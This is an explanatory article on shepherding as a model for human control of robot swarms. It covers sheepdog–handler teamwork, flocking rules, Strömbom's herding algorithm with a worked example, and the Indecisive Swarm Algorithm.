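# Shepherding as a model for human control of autonomous agent swarms

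## What is shepherding, and what control problem is it meant to solve?

Shepherding is a way to move a large group indirectly. A person directs one or a few guides, which move the group by approaching it. The group's members retreat from a guide but stay close to each other, so when some of them move, the rest follow. The idea comes from farmers using sheepdogs to herd sheep. Since the 1990s, engineers have turned it into algorithms and robots, mostly to steer swarms, which are groups of agents whose collective movement arises mainly from local interactions, without a central controller. In this literature, an agent can be an animal, a robot or a point in a simulation.

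One person cannot give separate orders to several hundred robots. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes this limit using the notation computer scientists use for algorithms, which here shows how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. If each robot searches its own area and needs the same attention, effort grows in proportion to n, or O(n). If the robots depend on each other but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when several push one box, effort grows faster than n because each new robot complicates the handling of the others. Effort stays constant, or O(1), when one action by the operator directs any number of robots. For example, an operator might draw a search region on a map and leave the robots to avoid collisions on their own.

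Shepherding is meant to keep the handler's effort constant, because the handler deals with one guide whether the flock numbers ten or a hundred. This will not always work. When a swarm has to divide, Kolling and colleagues put the effort between O(1) and O(n), or worse, and a flock that scatters presumably makes extra work for the handler too.

Some groups cannot be controlled by commands. Birds near a runway have no radio to receive them, and neither do fish. A rival's robots may have radios but will not obey an outsider. Pettinati and Arkin simulated a team that moves a rival's robots to a place that is bad for them, using one agent that pushes and several "shills" that pull.

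Harrison, Vo and Lien (2010), in *Scalable and Robust Shepherding via Deformable Shapes*, call the problem "highly underactuated", which means that the controller has far fewer inputs than there are things to control. A hundred sheep in a field have two hundred position coordinates, but the handler can hope to control only the dog's two. The sheep's positions depend on how they respond to the dog.

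### Handler, guide and guided agents

Abbass and Hunjet (2021), in *Smart Shepherding*, rank the farmer, the dog and the sheep by cognitive and physical ability. The cognitive order, from highest to lowest, is human, sheepdog, sheep. The physical order is sheepdog, sheep, human. A sheepdog can run at up to 50 km/h and a sheep at up to 40 km/h, while even a farmer who could sprint that fast would soon have to stop. Working together combines the dog's speed with the farmer's judgement.

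The handler is the human who directs the guide. The handler decides what the group should do and how to balance priorities such as speed and low stress on the animals, divides the job into tasks the guide knows how to perform, and chooses when to order each one. The guide is the agent that steers the group under the handler's command. It decides how to carry out the current order, including which side to approach from, how close to come, and when to stop, but it does not need to know the overall purpose. The guided agents are the members of the group. Each decides only its own next movement, based on what it senses nearby, and does not know the handler's goal.

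Abbass and Hunjet add to plain group steering the condition that the guide should look after the group while moving it. This means not frightening sheep more than necessary, and not driving robots into collisions or draining their batteries.

In many simulations, no handler directs the guide. A programmer fixes the goal location in advance, and the guide's own program does the planning that a farmer would do. Long, Sammut and colleagues (2020) define shepherding in roughly this way in *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach*, and call the artificial sheepdog the "shepherd". Abbass and Hunjet use the same word for the human farmer, and also for a planning program that would one day give orders to an artificial dog. In *Shepherding behaviors with multiple shepherds*, Lien, Rodríguez and colleagues use it for each member of a group of guides.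 Control theorists often call the guide the "herder" and the guided agent the "target". Readers therefore have to check whether a claim about "the shepherd" concerns a person, a dog or an algorithm.

### The rules inside a guided agent

Engineers usually model the guided agents with rules from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each one, and gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same rules. Later authors call them separation, alignment and cohesion:

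- Separation: steer away from nearby flockmates to avoid collisions.
- Alignment: match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
- Cohesion: steer towards the average position of nearby flockmates.

Cohesion works better when each boid steers for the centre of its nearby neighbours only. In an early version, every boid steered for the centre of the whole flock, so the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on that point at once, which does not look like flocking. With the local rule, a boid deep inside the flock gets almost no pull from cohesion because its neighbours surround it evenly, while a boid at the edge has neighbours on one side only and turns inward.

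Nothing in these rules gives the flock a destination. Abbass and Hunjet describe a guided agent as a boid with one extra force, a repulsion from the guide, and they add up all the forces on each agent at every time step. In a generic form, agent i updates its velocity v as follows:

vᵢ(t + 1) = vᵢ(t) + a·Sᵢ + b·Aᵢ + c·Cᵢ + d·Rᵢ

Here Sᵢ, Aᵢ and Cᵢ are the steering vectors for separation, alignment and cohesion. Rᵢ points from the guide towards the agent and is zero when the guide is out of range. The weights a, b, c and d set the strength of each influence. The agent moves by its new velocity, and the calculation repeats. Models differ in the details. Miki and Nakamura's simulation, which Long and colleagues review, left out alignment and added random movement. Some models make the repulsion stronger as the guide comes closer.

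The handler influences the sheep only through Rᵢ, which depends on where the guide stands. If one sheep has strayed and the dog goes round to the far side of it, R and C point the same way and the stray heads back to the flock. If the dog stands between the stray and the flock, R and C oppose each other, and the stray stays put or runs further off. Sheep that the dog never comes near also move, because their neighbours have moved. Without cohesion or alignment, the dog would have to chase the sheep one at a time, so Abbass and Hunjet expect a single dog to manage more sheep the more "disciplined" the sheep are.

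Reynolds found that adding up forces can fail when they point in opposite directions. If one rule turns a boid left and another turns it right, the two can cancel out and the boid can carry straight on into an obstacle. He fixed this by allocating the available acceleration to the rules in order of urgency. Shepherding models have mostly kept the weighted sum, and Long and colleagues point out that the right weights may change with the number of agents, the number of guides and the terrain.

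### Reactive and cognitive agents

An agent that runs this formula is reactive, meaning it maps what it senses now directly to an action, without memory, prediction or planning. A cognitive agent deliberates before it acts. It may remember earlier encounters, predict what others will do or pursue its own goal. In *Swarm Analytics*, Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022) treat the two as theoretical extremes, with practical designs often in between, and report that nearly all the literature on swarms relies on reactive agents.

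Reactive agents are practical because they need little computing power, respond fast, and follow rules that a person can read. But their designer has to foresee every situation that calls for a response. Abbass and Hunjet expect robust machines to be hybrids, with a reflex to dodge an imminent collision and a planner to choose a route around known obstacles.

Guides can be reactive or cognitive. Long and colleagues describe work by Özdemir, Gauci and Groß, who simulated guides with no memory or computation, only a single line-of-sight sensor whose reading set the motors directly. These guides often circled the group and slowly moved it towards the goal. Abbass and Hunjet envisage a much more cognitive guide that carries a model of the agents it steers and predicts how they will respond.

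The word "reactive" describes the guided agents in the model better than it describes real sheep. The model's formula has no term for memory, whereas sheep can recall up to 50 faces, of people or other sheep, for as long as two years, according to Long and colleagues.

### Other ways to steer a swarm

Kolling and colleagues sort swarm control methods into four classes: choosing a behaviour, changing parameters, altering the environment, and working through leaders. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, still uses these classes. The leader class includes two rather different methods, sending orders to selected members and using leaders whose movement the others copy.

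| Method | What the person controls | What the group's members must have |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast command | The behaviour or destination of the whole swarm | A receiver, and a stored program for each command |
| Parameter tuning | Weights or distances in the members' rules | Settings that an outsider can change |
| Beacons and virtual pheromones | Markers in the surroundings | Sensors and rules for reading the markers |
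| Orders to selected members | The actions of a few chosen members | Individual addresses and a working link |
| Leaders | The movement of a few members | A rule or habit of following |
| Shepherding | The movement of an outside guide | A tendency to avoid the guide and to stay together |

The animator could lead Reynolds's boids around with a broadcast command that changed the "migratory" target stored in each boid. A flock of wild birds has no stored target or other settings that a person could change, but it may still flee from a drone.

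The case for shepherding is weaker for robots that accept commands. Barca reports that one person has supervised a mixed swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles, managing the mission and leaving the vehicles to coordinate among themselves, so a large swarm does not by itself require a guide. The alternatives also have problems. Steering a swarm by tuning its parameters is hard because they act only through the interactions among members. In one well-known model of animal groups, the sizes of three zones around each agent help determine whether the group mills in a ring or travels in parallel, but Kolling and colleagues knew of no work in which a person had moved a group from one pattern to another by changing those sizes. Beacons did worse than direct selection of behaviours when untrained operators ran a foraging swarm.

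Leaders are the most similar method to guides, since in both cases a person moves a few agents and the rest respond, but the agents respond differently. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) tested two rules for how robots respond to leaders. Under "flooding", each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that has already done so. Under "consensus", each robot matches the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it senses. Flooding worked significantly better overall, though consensus had some advantages at lower speeds and in holding the swarm together. Both methods require a matching rule to be installed in every robot beforehand.

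Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues (2012), in *What Types of Interactions do Bio-Inspired Robot Swarms and Flocks Afford a Human?*, come closest to directly comparing leaders with repelling guides. In their simulations, a person influenced a flock through leaders, which the members follow, or through "predators", which repel them much as a sheepdog does. Leaders had more effect on a coherent flock. Predators could split a flock into smaller ones, which gave better results on some problems. So a leader is probably better for moving an intact group whose members will follow. The argument for a repelling guide rests mainly on groups that will not follow or that the operator wants to divide.

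Shepherding has an advantage in communication. Barca notes that adversaries often jam radio channels in military settings, and a remote guide needs only its own link to the handler, because it influences the group through whatever the members can sense. But Long and colleagues warn that the system can fail if a single guide fails, and that indirect influence suits only tasks that do not require precise movement.

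### History

The Robot Sheepdog Project began in the second half of the 1990s. Robots that work with people are generally designed on the assumption that the people will cooperate, and the team wanted to know what a robot could do with animals instead. They chose ducks because sheep seemed too big a first step, according to Oxford University Computing Laboratory's *Robot Sheepdog Project*. In *Experiments in automatic flock control*, Vaughan, Sumpter and colleagues (2000) present the result as the first robot to exploit and control an animal's behaviour for a useful task. *Shepherding Behaviors*, by Lien, Bayazit and colleagues (2004), simulated four behaviours: herding a group to a place, covering (taking it to every part of an area), patrolling (keeping it out of an area) and collecting scattered agents at a destination. Later authors mostly use "collecting" more narrowly, to mean pushing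 a stray back to the group. In 2014 Strömbom and colleagues published a simple algorithm, the basis for much later work, in which one guide alternates between collecting strays and driving the gathered group. Hussein Abbass and colleagues at the University of New South Wales, with partners in Australia's defence research organisation, made shepherding a model for human-swarm teaming, in which people and swarms work towards a shared goal and communicate in both directions. Their programme produced a review by Long and colleagues in 2020 and a book in 2021 that aimed to recreate a sheepdog's intelligence. Abbass and Hunjet called this goal modest by the standards of artificial intelligence, but judged that it was still far from being met.

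## How do a handler and a dog move a flock of sheep?

A sheepdog can move a flock because sheep bunch together when a threat approaches. The usual explanation is the "selfish herd" theory of the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton. If a predator appears at a random spot and takes the nearest animal, each animal's risk depends on how much ground lies closer to it than to any other animal. A sheep in a crowd has much less of this ground than a sheep grazing alone, so each sheep can lower its own risk by moving in among the others, and a tight flock forms without any sheep trying to help the rest.

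Selfish-herd theory is hard to test in the wild because nobody knows when a predator will attack. In *Selfish-herd behaviour of sheep under threat*, King, Wilson and colleagues (2012) used a sheepdog instead. They fitted 46 sheep and an Australian Kelpie with GPS units and sent the dog at the flock in three trials, according to Scientific American's *Lambs on the Lam Suggest Selfishness Motivates Herd Behavior*. Each time, the sheep moved towards the centre of the flock, and The Herald reported that the flock moved away at the same time. Engineers program both behaviours into their simulated sheep, as cohesion and repulsion.

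The sheep in King's study started to run when the dog neared a midpoint among neighbouring sheep, which suggests that they track each other's positions as well as the dog's. Most simulations use a simpler trigger, in which an agent reacts once the guide comes within a fixed range.

The evidence comes from only three trials with one flock and one dog, and the sheep may have been used to dogs. The GPS tracks also can't show why the sheep bunched. Sheep that had learned that bunching ends the chase would leave much the same tracks as sheep avoiding a predator. This hardly matters for herding, since the dog benefits from the bunching whatever the reason.

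In *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions*, Early, Aalders and colleagues (2020) coded the behaviour of dogs and sheep in farm yards. The most frequent behaviour was a single sheep breaking away from the flock, which happened more than three times a minute. Splits and escapes by whole groups were much rarer.

### Pressure and balance

Handlers use the word "pressure" for how threatening a dog or a person feels to the sheep. A dog adds pressure by coming closer, moving faster, approaching head-on or staring. It takes pressure off by stopping, lying down or turning away. Sheep walk under a little pressure and bolt under too much.

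The flock's heading depends on where the pressure comes from. A single animal has what stock handlers call a "point of balance" near its shoulder. Pressure from behind that point sends the animal forward, and pressure from in front of it makes the animal stop or turn back. For a flock, the balance point is where the dog has to be for the sheep to go where the handler wants.

If the flock is at the centre of a clock face and the handler is at six o'clock, the dog brings the sheep to the handler by going to twelve, the balance point. If the dog drifts towards eleven, the sheep veer towards five. The balance point moves when the sheep want to go somewhere else. If they are pulling towards an open gate at three o'clock, for example, the dog has to work from about one or two, so that its push and their pull together move the flock straight to the handler.

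In *Solving the shepherding problem* (2014), Strömbom, Mann and colleagues saw this positioning in the GPS recordings from King's trials. The dog approached until the sheep had gathered, then went to the side of the flock farthest from the destination and pushed. As the flock advanced, sheep on the flanks drifted outwards. The dog went round them, pushed them back towards the centre and returned to its place behind the flock. The standard shepherding algorithm uses the same two moves, and its simulated dog spent its time in much the same positions as the real one.

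### Commands and trials

A handler steers the dog with very few commands:

- Come-bye: circle the sheep clockwise.
- Away: circle the sheep anticlockwise.
- Walk up: go straight towards the sheep.
- Stop, or lie down: stay where you are.
- Look back: leave these sheep and go back for others.

The first two commands change the direction of the pressure, and the next two change its strength. None of them specifies where the flock should go, so the handler has to work that out and translate it into movements of the dog. At a distance, handlers whistle the commands. Country Life's *Whistle while you work* describes a shepherd, Mark Banham, working a collie on the far side of a valley. One long blast made the dog drop to the ground, and two short ones sent it round to the left of the sheep, changing their course.

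Sheepdog trials test these skills in competition. British landowners started them in 1873, according to *My Kingdom for a Barking Dog!* (Theunissen, 2025). The handler stands at a post, with a few sheep at the far end of the field. The dog runs out in a wide arc and stops behind the sheep without disturbing them (the "outrun"), then starts them moving, ideally at a walk (the "lift"). It brings them to the handler in a straight line (the "fetch") and pushes them away again through a series of gates (the "drive"). Driving takes more training than fetching because a collie's instinct is to stay on the opposite side of the sheep from its handler.

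The handler leaves the post for the last two tests and helps the dog. In the "shed", the dog comes into a gap between the sheep and cuts some of them off from the rest. In the "pen", the dog and handler work the sheep into a small enclosure. Shedding is especially difficult because the dog has to break up the bunching it relies on everywhere else.

### Handler and dog as one system

Distributed cognition is the idea that thinking can be spread across several people and their tools, as when a ship's crew works out its position from charts and instruments. *Human-Sheepdog Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Keil, 2015) extends this idea to sheepdog trials, based on observations of training and competition. A dog can't get round a trial course by itself, and the handler makes up for what it lacks. Keil calls this "scaffolding", a term psychologists use for the help a parent gives a child with a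 task slightly too hard for the child, although a handler's help is permanent.

The handler watches the sheep as well as the dog. If the sheep look unsettled and about to bolt, the handler tells the dog to sit until they calm down, according to a summary by the anthropologist Marcus Baynes-Rock.

Handlers also have to know when to let the dog decide. *Interspecies perception*, a blog post, relays a story from Keil and the anthropologist Greg Downey about a handler called Damian, who deliberately gave his dog Whiskey a bad order, to circle clockwise when that was likely to make the three sheep bolt. Whiskey was reluctant to go, and the sheep did get away. Damian said the dog thought it was "a bad call". Another handler, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, admitted after a poor run that the dog had read the sheep correctly and the commands had been wrong.

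These are handlers' interpretations of their own dogs, and so weak evidence of what a dog understands. Whiskey may simply have disliked leaving the balance point. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the most obedient guide is the best. The handler is often hundreds of metres away and the dog is close to the sheep, so the dog may notice first that an order will go wrong.

Keil describes the handler and dog as one system, though all this could also be described as close cooperation between the two. Keil's description matters for building an artificial sheepdog because, if a good run depends on both partners, an engineer who copies only the dog leaves out part of what moves the sheep.

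### How dogs control very small flocks

Working dogs regularly move 80 sheep or more, but trials often use only three to five, which are harder to control. Chakrabortty and Bhamla's *Controlling noisy herds* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) examines how dogs handle such small flocks. The two researchers talked to dog trainers and studied over 25 hours of trial footage from YouTube, according to Bhamla Lab's own summary, *Controlling Noisy Herds*. They used existing footage because filming from above with drones can distract working dogs, and they recorded only whether each sheep faced towards the dog, away from it, left or right.

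The dogs first got the sheep facing the right way while the flock was more or less standing still, then increased the pressure to make it move. In 82% of cases, the sheep moved only after the flock had lined up correctly. In 83%, a moving flock halted when any sheep turned off course, and the dog had to start again. The videos can't show how much of this the dog causes, because sheep that face in different directions might fail to set off together whatever the dog does.

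To explain the pattern, Chakrabortty and Bhamla simulated five sheep that turn on the spot. Each faces north, south, east or west, and the dog stands to the south. Three things can make a sheep turn, each at random moments and with its own average rate. It can copy the direction of another sheep (rate γ), react to the dog (rate α) or turn for no particular reason (rate ε, the "noise"). The researchers then defined two of the handlers' terms as ratios:

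- Pressure, P = α/γ: how strongly a sheep that is facing the dog responds to it, compared with how strongly it responds to other sheep.
- Lightness, L: how strongly a sheep standing side-on to the dog responds, as a fraction of its response when facing the dog. It runs from 0 to 1.

A sheep with its back to the dog does not react to it. So once all five sheep face away, neither the dog nor copying each other can turn them, and they stay aligned until one turns at random. In the simulations, more pressure from the dog made the sheep line up sooner but did not affect how long they stayed lined up. A dog that hesitates while they are aligned will probably lose its chance to move them together.

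Handlers call sheep "light" if they respond to slight cues and panic easily, and "heavy" if they ignore mild pressure. In the model, light sheep (L = 0.9) soon turned their backs to the dog and mostly stayed that way. Heavy sheep (L = 0.1) often ended up side-on to the dog, a position in which they hardly respond to it, and kept turning together between east and west. Similar behaviour appeared in the trial videos.

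To split the flock instead, the dog and the handler stand on opposite sides and try to send some sheep east and others west. Very light sheep are difficult to split because they react even when side-on and never settle in either direction. Very heavy sheep are also difficult, and those in between are the easiest. For both tasks, the best pressure was the highest the sheep would take without starting to move.

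Five sheep are harder to control than fifty. Chakrabortty and Bhamla extended the model to larger flocks and found three kinds of behaviour. Sheep graze when noise dominates, flock when copying dominates, and flee individually when the dog dominates. Fifty sheep flock over a wide range of pressures, although an extreme threat, such as an untrained dog, can still scatter them. Three to five sheep flock only within a narrow range. They ignore the dog if the pressure is slightly too low and run off separately if it is slightly too high.

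This part of the study is more tentative. The model was meant for flocks of up to five, and the study describes its map of the three behaviours as qualitative. It compares the map with four earlier studies of sheep, but only King's used a dog, and none of the four examined a very small flock under threat.

### The Indecisive Swarm Algorithm

A small flock is unpredictable because each sheep switches between following the others and fleeing the dog. To test whether this switching could ever help the dog, Chakrabortty and Bhamla compared two kinds of simulated sheep that could move. "Averaging" sheep combine the influence of the dog, the other sheep and noise into one direction, much like the weighted sum in most shepherding models. "Indecisive" sheep respond to one influence at a time and switch between them at random.

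With little noise (ε/γ = 0.08), both flocks reached the target, and the averaging sheep got there faster. With ten times as much noise, only the indecisive sheep arrived, and they were slow. The simulated dog split the indecisive flock every time but could not split the averaging flock at any noise level. It could control the indecisive sheep only by using the two steps; otherwise, the flock scattered.

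The Indecisive Swarm Algorithm applies the same switching to robots. At each step, an agent turns directly away from the controller with probability p, and otherwise copies the direction of one other agent. If p is 0.1 in a swarm of 50, about five agents respond to the controller at any step, and probably a different five at the next. Chakrabortty and Bhamla compared this rule with two common alternatives by having a simulated controller push a swarm along a set path.

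| Rule | What each agent responds to | Result on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The controller and all the other agents at once | Overshot at the edges, and needed strong pushes to turn back |
| Indecisive | The controller or one other agent, chosen afresh at each step | Stayed on the path with weak pushes |
| Fixed leader-follower | The controller or one other agent, chosen once and kept | Often broke up into clusters and missed the target |

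All three rules are versions of one process in which agents change direction at regular intervals, and the network of who responds to whom changes at intervals of its own. Chakrabortty and Bhamla call the ratio of the two intervals "temporality":

T = τ_d / τ_n

Here τ_d is the time between changes of direction and τ_n the time between changes of the network. At T = 3, the network changes three times before an agent turns, and the agent averages what it received. As T grows, the swarm behaves more like the averaging swarm. At T = 0.5, an agent keeps the same source for two turns, and as T approaches zero, the sources become permanent, as with fixed leaders. The indecisive rule corresponds to T = 1, where an agent has one new source for every turn.

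To measure effort, the researchers found, at each step, the weakest push that kept the swarm on the path. They expressed its strength as I = p/(1 − p), the weight on the controller divided by the weight on other agents, and summed ½I² over the run. Across 1,500 simulations, effort was lowest at T = 1 for every group size tested.

Bhamla explains the result by imagining a smoke-filled room in which one person can see the exit, but the others don't know who. If everyone averages everyone's guesses, the one good guess gets lost. If each person picks someone and follows them permanently, some will go round in circles. If people keep changing whom they follow, the right direction has a chance to spread.

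Georgia Tech's *Sheepdogs Reveal a Better Way to Guide Robot Swarms* presents the lower effort as a result for noisy conditions. In the preprint, the evidence on noise comes from a comparison using simulated sheep, which did not include fixed leaders. The robots on the path never turned at random, because the researchers set ε to zero, so the only randomness was in whom they followed. The path test therefore supports the algorithm when the controller's influence is weak, but provides less evidence about erratic robots.

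The algorithm also controls the guided agents rather than the guide, so somebody has to install it in every robot. That rules out using it on wild birds or a rival's machines. The researchers suggest it could be used for drones, self-driving cars and AI agents, but all the tests so far have been simulations. Ted Pavlic, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who had no part in the study, told Scientific American for *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching ‘sheepdog YouTube’* that indecisiveness stops a group from "binding up". That could help with deadlocks like those in which self-driving cars have recently blocked each other.

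### What engineers kept and what they dropped

Engineers have copied where the dog stands and how the sheep move in response. Some have also based interfaces on the handler's commands.

The usual models mostly leave out the sheep's orientation. They treat each agent as a point that can immediately move in any direction, so the guide never has to line up the flock before moving it. The weighted sum in these models is also a form of averaging, and in Chakrabortty and Bhamla's simulations averaging produced a flock that would not split.

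Herding algorithms also leave out the dog's breeding and training. *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background*, a review of herding dogs' welfare, describes herding as a modified predatory instinct that dogs largely inherit but that needs proper training. A programmer can specify where the guide should go more easily than how much pressure a particular flock will tolerate. Many algorithms use a fixed distance, whereas a good dog would adjust to the sheep in front of it.

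The simulation also has no handler to notice that the sheep are about to bolt and tell the dog to lie down. The GPS trials could not have provided data on this, because the dog was experienced and worked with minimal direction. Strömbom and colleagues suggested repeating the trials with several dogs, and with owners whose dogs differ in ability, to learn how much experience contributes.

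## How does the standard shepherding algorithm work?

In the standard algorithm, published by Strömbom and colleagues in 2014, one guide switches between collecting and driving. Earlier algorithms could herd small groups with one guide, but typically needed several for more than about 40 agents. A single working dog can manage a larger flock, and Strömbom and colleagues wanted to know what the dog does differently. At every time step, their guide checks how spread out the flock is and chooses between the two behaviours accordingly.

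### How the guided agents move

An agent far from the guide "grazes". It mostly stands still, with occasional small random movements, and backs away from any neighbour that comes too close. When the guide comes within 65 metres, the agent takes a new heading, H′, from a weighted sum of five directions:

H′ = h·Ĥ + c·Ĉ + ρₐ·R̂ₐ + ρₛ·R̂ₛ + e·ε̂

| Term | Direction | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ĥ (inertia) | The way the agent was already heading | h = 0.5 |
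| Ĉ (attraction) | Towards the centre of the agent's n nearest neighbours | c = 1.05 |
| R̂ₐ (spacing) | Away from neighbours closer than a distance rₐ, typically 2 metres | ρₐ = 2 |
| R̂ₛ (repulsion from the guide) | Straight away from the guide | ρₛ = 1 |
| ε̂ (noise) | Random | e = 0.3 |

Each direction enters the sum as a vector of length one, so a guide 60 metres away repels an agent as strongly as a guide 5 metres away. The sum has no alignment term. The agent then moves one metre in the direction of the sum, regardless of the sum's size.

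Strömbom and colleagues ordered the weights deliberately. Spacing has the largest weight because otherwise a big flock could not keep its size. Attraction outweighs repulsion from the guide because real sheep bunch together when a dog appears instead of immediately scattering. Inertia has less weight than any of the interactions and only smooths out sharp turns.

Attraction is only 0.05 stronger than repulsion, so fetching a lone stray depends on where the guide stands. If the guide is on the far side of the stray from the flock, the two forces add up to 2.05 and the stray heads firmly back. If the guide is between the stray and the flock, the forces act in opposite directions. The remaining pull of 0.05 is much weaker than inertia or noise, so the stray keeps going the same way or wanders off at random.

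### How the guide moves

The guide knows where every agent is and where the goal is. At each step, it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. Stopping: if any agent is within 3rₐ, stand still.
2. Collecting: if the agent furthest from the flock's centre is more than f(N) away from it, head for a point just behind that agent. The point is a distance rₐ beyond the agent, on the line from the centre through the agent.
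3. Driving: otherwise, head for a point behind the flock, a distance rₐ√N from its centre, on the line from the goal through the centre.

The "centre" is the average position of all N agents, and the switch between collecting and driving happens at

f(N) = rₐ·N^(2/3)

The guide moves 1.5 metres per step, while the sheep move 1 metre. Some random noise in the guide's direction frees it from deadlocks. The task ends when the centre of the flock is close enough to the goal.

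A threshold of rₐ√N would require the sheep to form a perfect circle, so Strömbom and colleagues raised the exponent of N from 1/2 to 2/3 to allow for flocks that are not round. If the threshold is too small, the guide keeps fetching sheep that would have stayed with the flock anyway, and if it is too large, the guide drives a flock that is already scattering. *Disturbances in Influence of a Shepherding Agent* (Nguyen, Garratt and colleagues, 2020) tested thresholds up to 15 metres above and below the standard one and found that the best threshold depended on the amount of noise.

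The stopping rule comes from the field trials, where the dog rarely went close to the sheep because that splits a flock. The guide stops at 3rₐ from the stray, and the collecting point is only rₐ from the stray, so the guide cannot reach the point while the stray stays still. The guide aims for the point and follows the retreating stray in short bursts, stopping whenever it gets too close.

### A worked example

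For a flock of 46 sheep with rₐ = 1 metre, the values Strömbom and colleagues used to compare their model with real sheep, the threshold is 46^(2/3), or about 12.8 metres. In this example, the centre of the flock is at (100, 100), the goal is at (0, 0) and a stray is at (100, 115), with coordinates in metres.

The stray is 15 metres from the centre, which is over the threshold, so the guide goes to collect it. The collecting point is one metre beyond the stray, at (100, 116). If the guide arrives from the north, it stops at about (100, 118), three metres from the stray. The stray moves south, towards the flock, and the guide follows. Every other sheep is also close enough to react to the guide, so collecting the stray pushes the whole flock south, although the goal is to the south-west.

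Suppose the stray gets back to (100, 110) and no other sheep is more than 12.8 metres from the flock's centre. The guide then switches to driving. The driving point is √46, or about 6.8 metres, from the centre on the side away from the goal, so the guide's repulsion pushes the flock towards the goal. The line from the goal through the centre runs at 45 degrees, which puts the driving point 4.8 metres beyond the centre on each axis, at (104.8, 104.8), ignoring the shift of about 0.1 metres in the centre when the stray returns.

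The guide goes to each point in a straight line, even if the line passes close to the flock. Long and colleagues point out that Miki and Nakamura's earlier algorithm planned these moves more carefully, and that the simpler approach probably makes both the sheep and the guide run further than necessary.

Later papers put the driving point in different places. Strömbom and colleagues' table of parameters puts it rₐ√N "behind the flock", which could mean behind the centre or behind the last sheep. Nguyen and colleagues measure from the centre, as in the example. *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022) uses a distance of f(N) instead, which would move the point to about (109.1, 109.1). *Transparent Machine Education of Neural Networks for Swarm Shepherding* (2019) puts it at the outer edge of the herd. All three points are on the same line, so a guide that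 has reached any of them pushes in the same direction. But a guide coming round from the side takes a wider path to a more distant point, so two programs described as using "Strömbom's algorithm" may produce different results.

### What happened in the simulations

The guide weaved from side to side behind the flock, although nobody had programmed it to. It would drive the flock until a sheep drifted off one side, collect it, then find another drifting off the opposite side. According to Long and colleagues, the same zigzag emerged in Miki and Nakamura's simulation but was programmed into several other designs, including Lien and colleagues'.

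The guide's success depended mainly on n, the number of neighbours that attracted each sheep. Strömbom and colleagues tested flocks of 2 to 150 sheep with every possible value of n. They ran each combination 50 times, with a limit of 8,000 steps per run.

- When n was at least about 0.53N, the guide always succeeded.
- When n was below both 0.53N and 3 log N, it rarely did.
- In flocks of more than 30, there was a range in between where success became gradually less likely as n fell.

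For 100 sheep, this means that the guide reliably succeeded if each sheep was drawn to at least 53 others. Success was rare below about 14, if the logarithm is the natural one. Sheep that respond to only a few neighbours tend to split into separate groups, which hold together but aren't drawn back to each other. The average position of all the sheep may then be in the empty space between groups, which makes it a poor indication of where the flock is.

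Distance was much less of a problem. With 46 sheep, moving the goal further away did not affect the success rate, and the average time rose in proportion to the distance. The share of time the guide spent collecting rose with flock size up to 40 sheep, then fell steadily, because larger flocks were less likely to split.

The algorithm depends on flocking because one push can then move many agents at once. In *Robot Collection and Transport of Objects*, Strömbom and King (2018) adapted the collecting rule to a robot that moved loose discs. Because the discs don't flock, the robot had to push them to the collection zone individually or in small clusters. It took an average of 68 steps to collect two discs and 671 to collect sixteen.

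### Does a real dog follow the same rules?

The simulated guide behaved much like the dog in King's three GPS trials. Both were most often about 10 metres from the centre of the flock and spent similar shares of their time in driving and collecting positions.

The match in distance is weaker evidence because the researchers set some of the model's parameters to mimic these animals. For example, they reduced rₐ from 2 metres to 1 and had each sheep respond to the whole flock.

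The comparison of driving and collecting is also quite loose, because it uses only the dog's position. A dog counted as driving if it was almost directly behind the flock, and as collecting if it was on the same side as the furthest sheep or on exactly the opposite side. Strömbom and colleagues included the opposite side because sheep on one flank often try to escape when the dog goes to the other. But a dog that swept from side to side without looking for strays might also spend a lot of time in these positions, so the tracks are consistent with the algorithm but cannot show that the dog was using it. Strömbom and colleagues suggested tracking a dog's eyes to find out whether it looks at the gaps between sheep, as the algorithm assumes.

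### A guide that cannot see the whole flock

The standard guide needs to know where every sheep is. To deal with flocks that split, Strömbom and colleagues also tried a guide that applies the same rules to only the 20 nearest sheep. It brings one group to the goal, then goes back for another.

In early tests, this guide often got stuck in the middle of several groups. The researchers reduced the problem by giving it a blind zone behind it, so that it would ignore some of them. With 201 sheep, each attracted to 20 neighbours, the guide brought in the whole flock in 56 of 100 runs. Failed runs usually still brought in part of the flock, and with 200 sheep the guide delivered about 80% of them on average.

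When this guide failed, it was typically trapped between two or more clusters, switching from one to another. Strömbom and colleagues suggest that a person could fix this by instructing the dog or robot. A handler's "look back" command does something similar.

### Changing which agent the guide goes for

The standard guide can waste time on sheep that do not need fetching. In the worked example, suppose the stray is at (85, 85), directly between the flock and the goal. It is 21 metres from the flock's centre, so the guide runs round to the goal side of it and pushes it away from the goal. The flock would soon have reached and absorbed it anyway. *Path Planning for Shepherding a Swarm in a Cluttered Environment* (2020) changes the rule so that the guide ignores strays in a band between the flock and the goal and collects the furthest of the others. This avoids unnecessary trips, provided the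 strays ahead stay where they are and join the flock when it arrives.

Another option is to do without the switch. *Route Design in Sheepdog System* (2023) describes Tsunoda and colleagues' "farthest agent targeting", which always sends the guide towards the sheep furthest from the goal. The guide is also repelled by the nearest sheep, which stops it running into the flock, and by the goal, which keeps it on the far side of the flock. The furthest sheep is always at the back, so pushing it forward tends to gather and move the flock at the same time. The guide doesn't need to calculate the flock's centre or choose a threshold. According to Long and colleagues, the method also worked better than the standard one when the guide had only a camera's view of the flock. But the designer still has to balance the three forces on the guide.

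Neither change helps if some agents follow the guide instead of avoiding it. A follower stays close to the guide and prevents it from keeping a good driving position. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud, 2026) added a third behaviour for this case. If the nearest agent is coming closer rather than moving away, the guide walks straight to the goal and lets it follow. When no agents are following any more, the guide goes back to herding the rest.

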